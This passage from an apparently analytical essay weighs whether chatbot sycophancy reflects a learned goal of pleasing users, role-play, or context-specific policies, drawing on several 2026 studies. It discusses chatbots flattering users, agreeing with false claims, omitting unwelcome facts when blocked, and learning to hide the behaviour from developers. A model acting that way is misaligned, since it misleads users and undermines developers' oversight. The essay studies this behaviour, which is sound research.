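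The original Gemma model had scored about 0.65 on these questions before this training, so the reward mainly selected a policy and taught the model little about the subject. Refusing B-labelled questions earned no reward in training, but it was part of the policy that did. A chatbot might similarly have a policy that corrects users' arithmetic but agrees with their politics. Rewarding correct arithmetic would then strengthen the political agreement too. An observer might wrongly suspect that the chatbot had a hidden goal of pleasing people about politics.

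The demonstration shows that training can work this way, but Barzdukas and colleagues created the two policies themselves and gave them explicit names. Evidence that chatbots contain such bundles is indirect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often a model agreed with each of two opposing stances on 25 topics, and used the lower rate as the topic's score. A high score means the model agrees with whichever side the user takes. The scores varied by topic and predicted how much steering would change the model's agreement (correlation 0.88, or 0.84 on 12 new topics). These differences fit policies tied to particular contexts, but they could also arise if a model had a general goal of pleasing users and was more confident of the facts on some topics than on others.

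### Would one goal produce both kinds of shift?

Fu and colleagues conclude from their political experiment that susceptibility is not a single trait. Their result supports an argument against a learned goal:

1. If one goal of agreeing with users caused both opinion-driven and identity-driven shifts, models in which the goal was stronger would shift more in both cases.
2. In fact, models that shift more in response to identity tend to shift less in response to opinions.
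3. So one goal does not cause both shifts.

The second premise rests on the correlation of −0.76 across 13 models, and that result depends partly on the measure. In the experiment with political personas, Fu and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, each signal explained. By that measure, identity mattered at least as much as opinion in all five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.2, which the original measure had ranked among the most sensitive to opinions. This calculation covered only three user groups, so it doesn't overturn the correlation, but it makes the contrast between models less clear.

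A bigger weakness of the first premise is its assumption that a goal of a given strength produces similar shifts whatever the cue. A chatbot with the goal of pleasing a user must first predict what would please them, and it can make different predictions from a profile than from an argument. Suppose two models have equally strong goals, and each shifts its answer by 10 points multiplied by its confidence that doing so will please the user. One is 80% confident when it sees a political label but only 20% confident when it reads an argument, because it infers that people who argue enjoy a debate. The other model's confidence levels are reversed. The first shifts by 8 points for identity and 2 for opinion, and the second by 2 and 8. The negative relationship between identity and opinion shifts comes entirely from the models' different inferences about users.

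This defence works only if someone can measure those inferences separately. Otherwise, someone defending the learned-goal explanation could invent whatever expectations fit the results, as with the lectern. Researchers could show each model two replies, ask which the user would prefer, and check whether its answers predict how its own replies shift. Fu and colleagues did not collect such predictions.

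The defence also doesn't work for the simpler goal of matching the user's view. A stated opinion reveals that view directly, whereas a label only hints at it, so the opinion should affect a model with this goal at least as much. Kimi-K2.5 followed labels but moved away from stated opinions, which is hard to reconcile with a general goal of matching users. The correlation across models doesn't rule out that some models might have this goal while others have only habits.

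Behaviour is more consistent within a single kind of cue. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models that more often gave up correct answers for a user's wrong opinion were less likely to correct their own mistakes when the user was wrong (a correlation of −0.65). This could reflect a goal, but a general tendency to give users' claims too much weight would also explain it.

Researchers disagree about whether praise belongs to the same tendency as other forms of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise and subtler forms of social sycophancy, such as validation, as measures of one tendency to flatter and affirm users. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions for praise and agreement, which suggests that the two are distinct, though they allow that the behaviours may share further structure that their linear methods would miss. A goal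 of pleasing the user could be part of that structure.

### Would a chatbot find another way to please?

Goals also differ from simple patterns because a system with a goal may try another method when its usual one fails. Bennett points out that knowing what an animal wants supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Ngo and colleagues discuss a more worrying version, the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system that strongly pursues a goal exploits small loopholes in its constraints. If developers stopped a sycophantic chatbot from endorsing false claims, it might switch to praising the user's independent mind or leaving out unwelcome facts. A chatbot that had only learned a pattern of endorsement, the argument goes, would stop endorsing the claims without switching to another method.

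A chatbot with a strong goal of pleasing users might still look inflexible, because it can find new methods only if it has the necessary skills and can tell that the old method has failed. A chatbot that only matches patterns can also appear to change methods. Suppose a chatbot with no goal agrees outright with 50% of mistaken users, praises 20% without endorsing their claim, and plainly corrects 30%. If developers block outright agreement and the other two responses expand in proportion, praise doubles to 40% and correction to 60%, even though the chatbot hasn't looked for another way to please users.

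The increase in praise would be better evidence of a goal if it replaced plain correction. The evidence would be stronger still if the chatbot adopted a method that had never earned approval in training, because training could not have reinforced that method directly.

Existing experiments only partly test whether a model has learned a goal or is matching patterns. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B away from agreeing with users' correct claims, praise and false agreement hardly changed, so there was no sign that the model compensated for the lost agreement. But the model was answering simple sums and factual questions, and no user reaction indicated that anything had gone wrong, so even a model with a goal might not have tried another way to achieve it.

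Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in recent commercial models. A model with a goal of pleasing users might have compensated with extra sympathy, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 both became colder. This also counts against the idea that models automatically search for other ways to please users, though the prompt may have replaced the goal instead of blocking one way of pursuing it.

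When Liu and colleagues instructed Doubao not to accommodate users' false views, it answered "Uncertain" half the time. This may have been a less obvious way to avoid contradicting people. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction made the model cautious. The clearest evidence that a model's choices can depend on the reward it expects comes from the tests of o3's beliefs about graders, but those tests did not concern users' opinions.

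A more direct test would have a chatbot learn a user's preferences from their reactions. One simulated user could respond coldly to agreement and praise but warmly when the chatbot asked how they had reached their view. A second user could do the reverse. Neither would state a preference, because the chatbot might treat that as an instruction. A chatbot that wanted to please should ask the first user more questions and agree more with the second, without further training. Success on one pair could still come from a learned rule about conversation, so researchers would need to repeat the test with more unusual preferences.

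### Is the dispute only about words?

Whether a chatbot has learned a goal or only matches patterns is partly a question of definition. If a chatbot pleases people by many methods and changes them when they fail, Dennett would say that it has the goal of pleasing people, even if nobody can find a representation of approval inside it. Someone who requires an internal representation would withhold judgement, but both might predict the same next reply. Shanahan and colleagues similarly accept that the difference between acting for oneself and role-playing it "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play affects the world.

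The accounts can also be combined. A chatbot might play a character with goals, and training might select a policy that plans. In their simplest forms, though, they lead us to expect different behaviour:

| Situation | Represented goal of pleasing the user | Role-play | Bundle of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt assigns a blunt character | Looks for ways to please that suit the character | Agrees less | Changes only if the prompt triggers another policy |
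| The user expresses a view in a form that was rare in training | Still agrees if it understands the view | Still agrees if the character would | May not agree, because the usual trigger is missing |
| The user's reactions show that agreement annoys them | Tries something else | Adapts if the character would | Carries on unless the reactions trigger another policy |
| Researchers weaken the representation of expected approval | Agrees less on many topics | Changes little, unless the character seeks approval | Changes little, or only in some contexts |

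The table has no column for Dennett's account because he would accept whichever description best predicted a chatbot's behaviour. If the chatbot behaved as described in the column for a represented goal, he would say it wanted to please the user, even before anyone had examined its internals.

Llama agreed much less when in character, which fits the role-play column of the first row. But Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai measured only agreement, so they could have missed other ways of pleasing the user.

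These differences affect how a developer should respond. If a chatbot has separate policies for different contexts, training it to stop agreeing with users about carbon taxes may leave it just as agreeable about vaccines, so training has to cover many subjects. If agreement belongs to the assistant character, making that character more candid could help across subjects. If the chatbot has the goal of pleasing users, penalising obvious agreement could teach it to hide the behaviour better, a risk Cotra describes.
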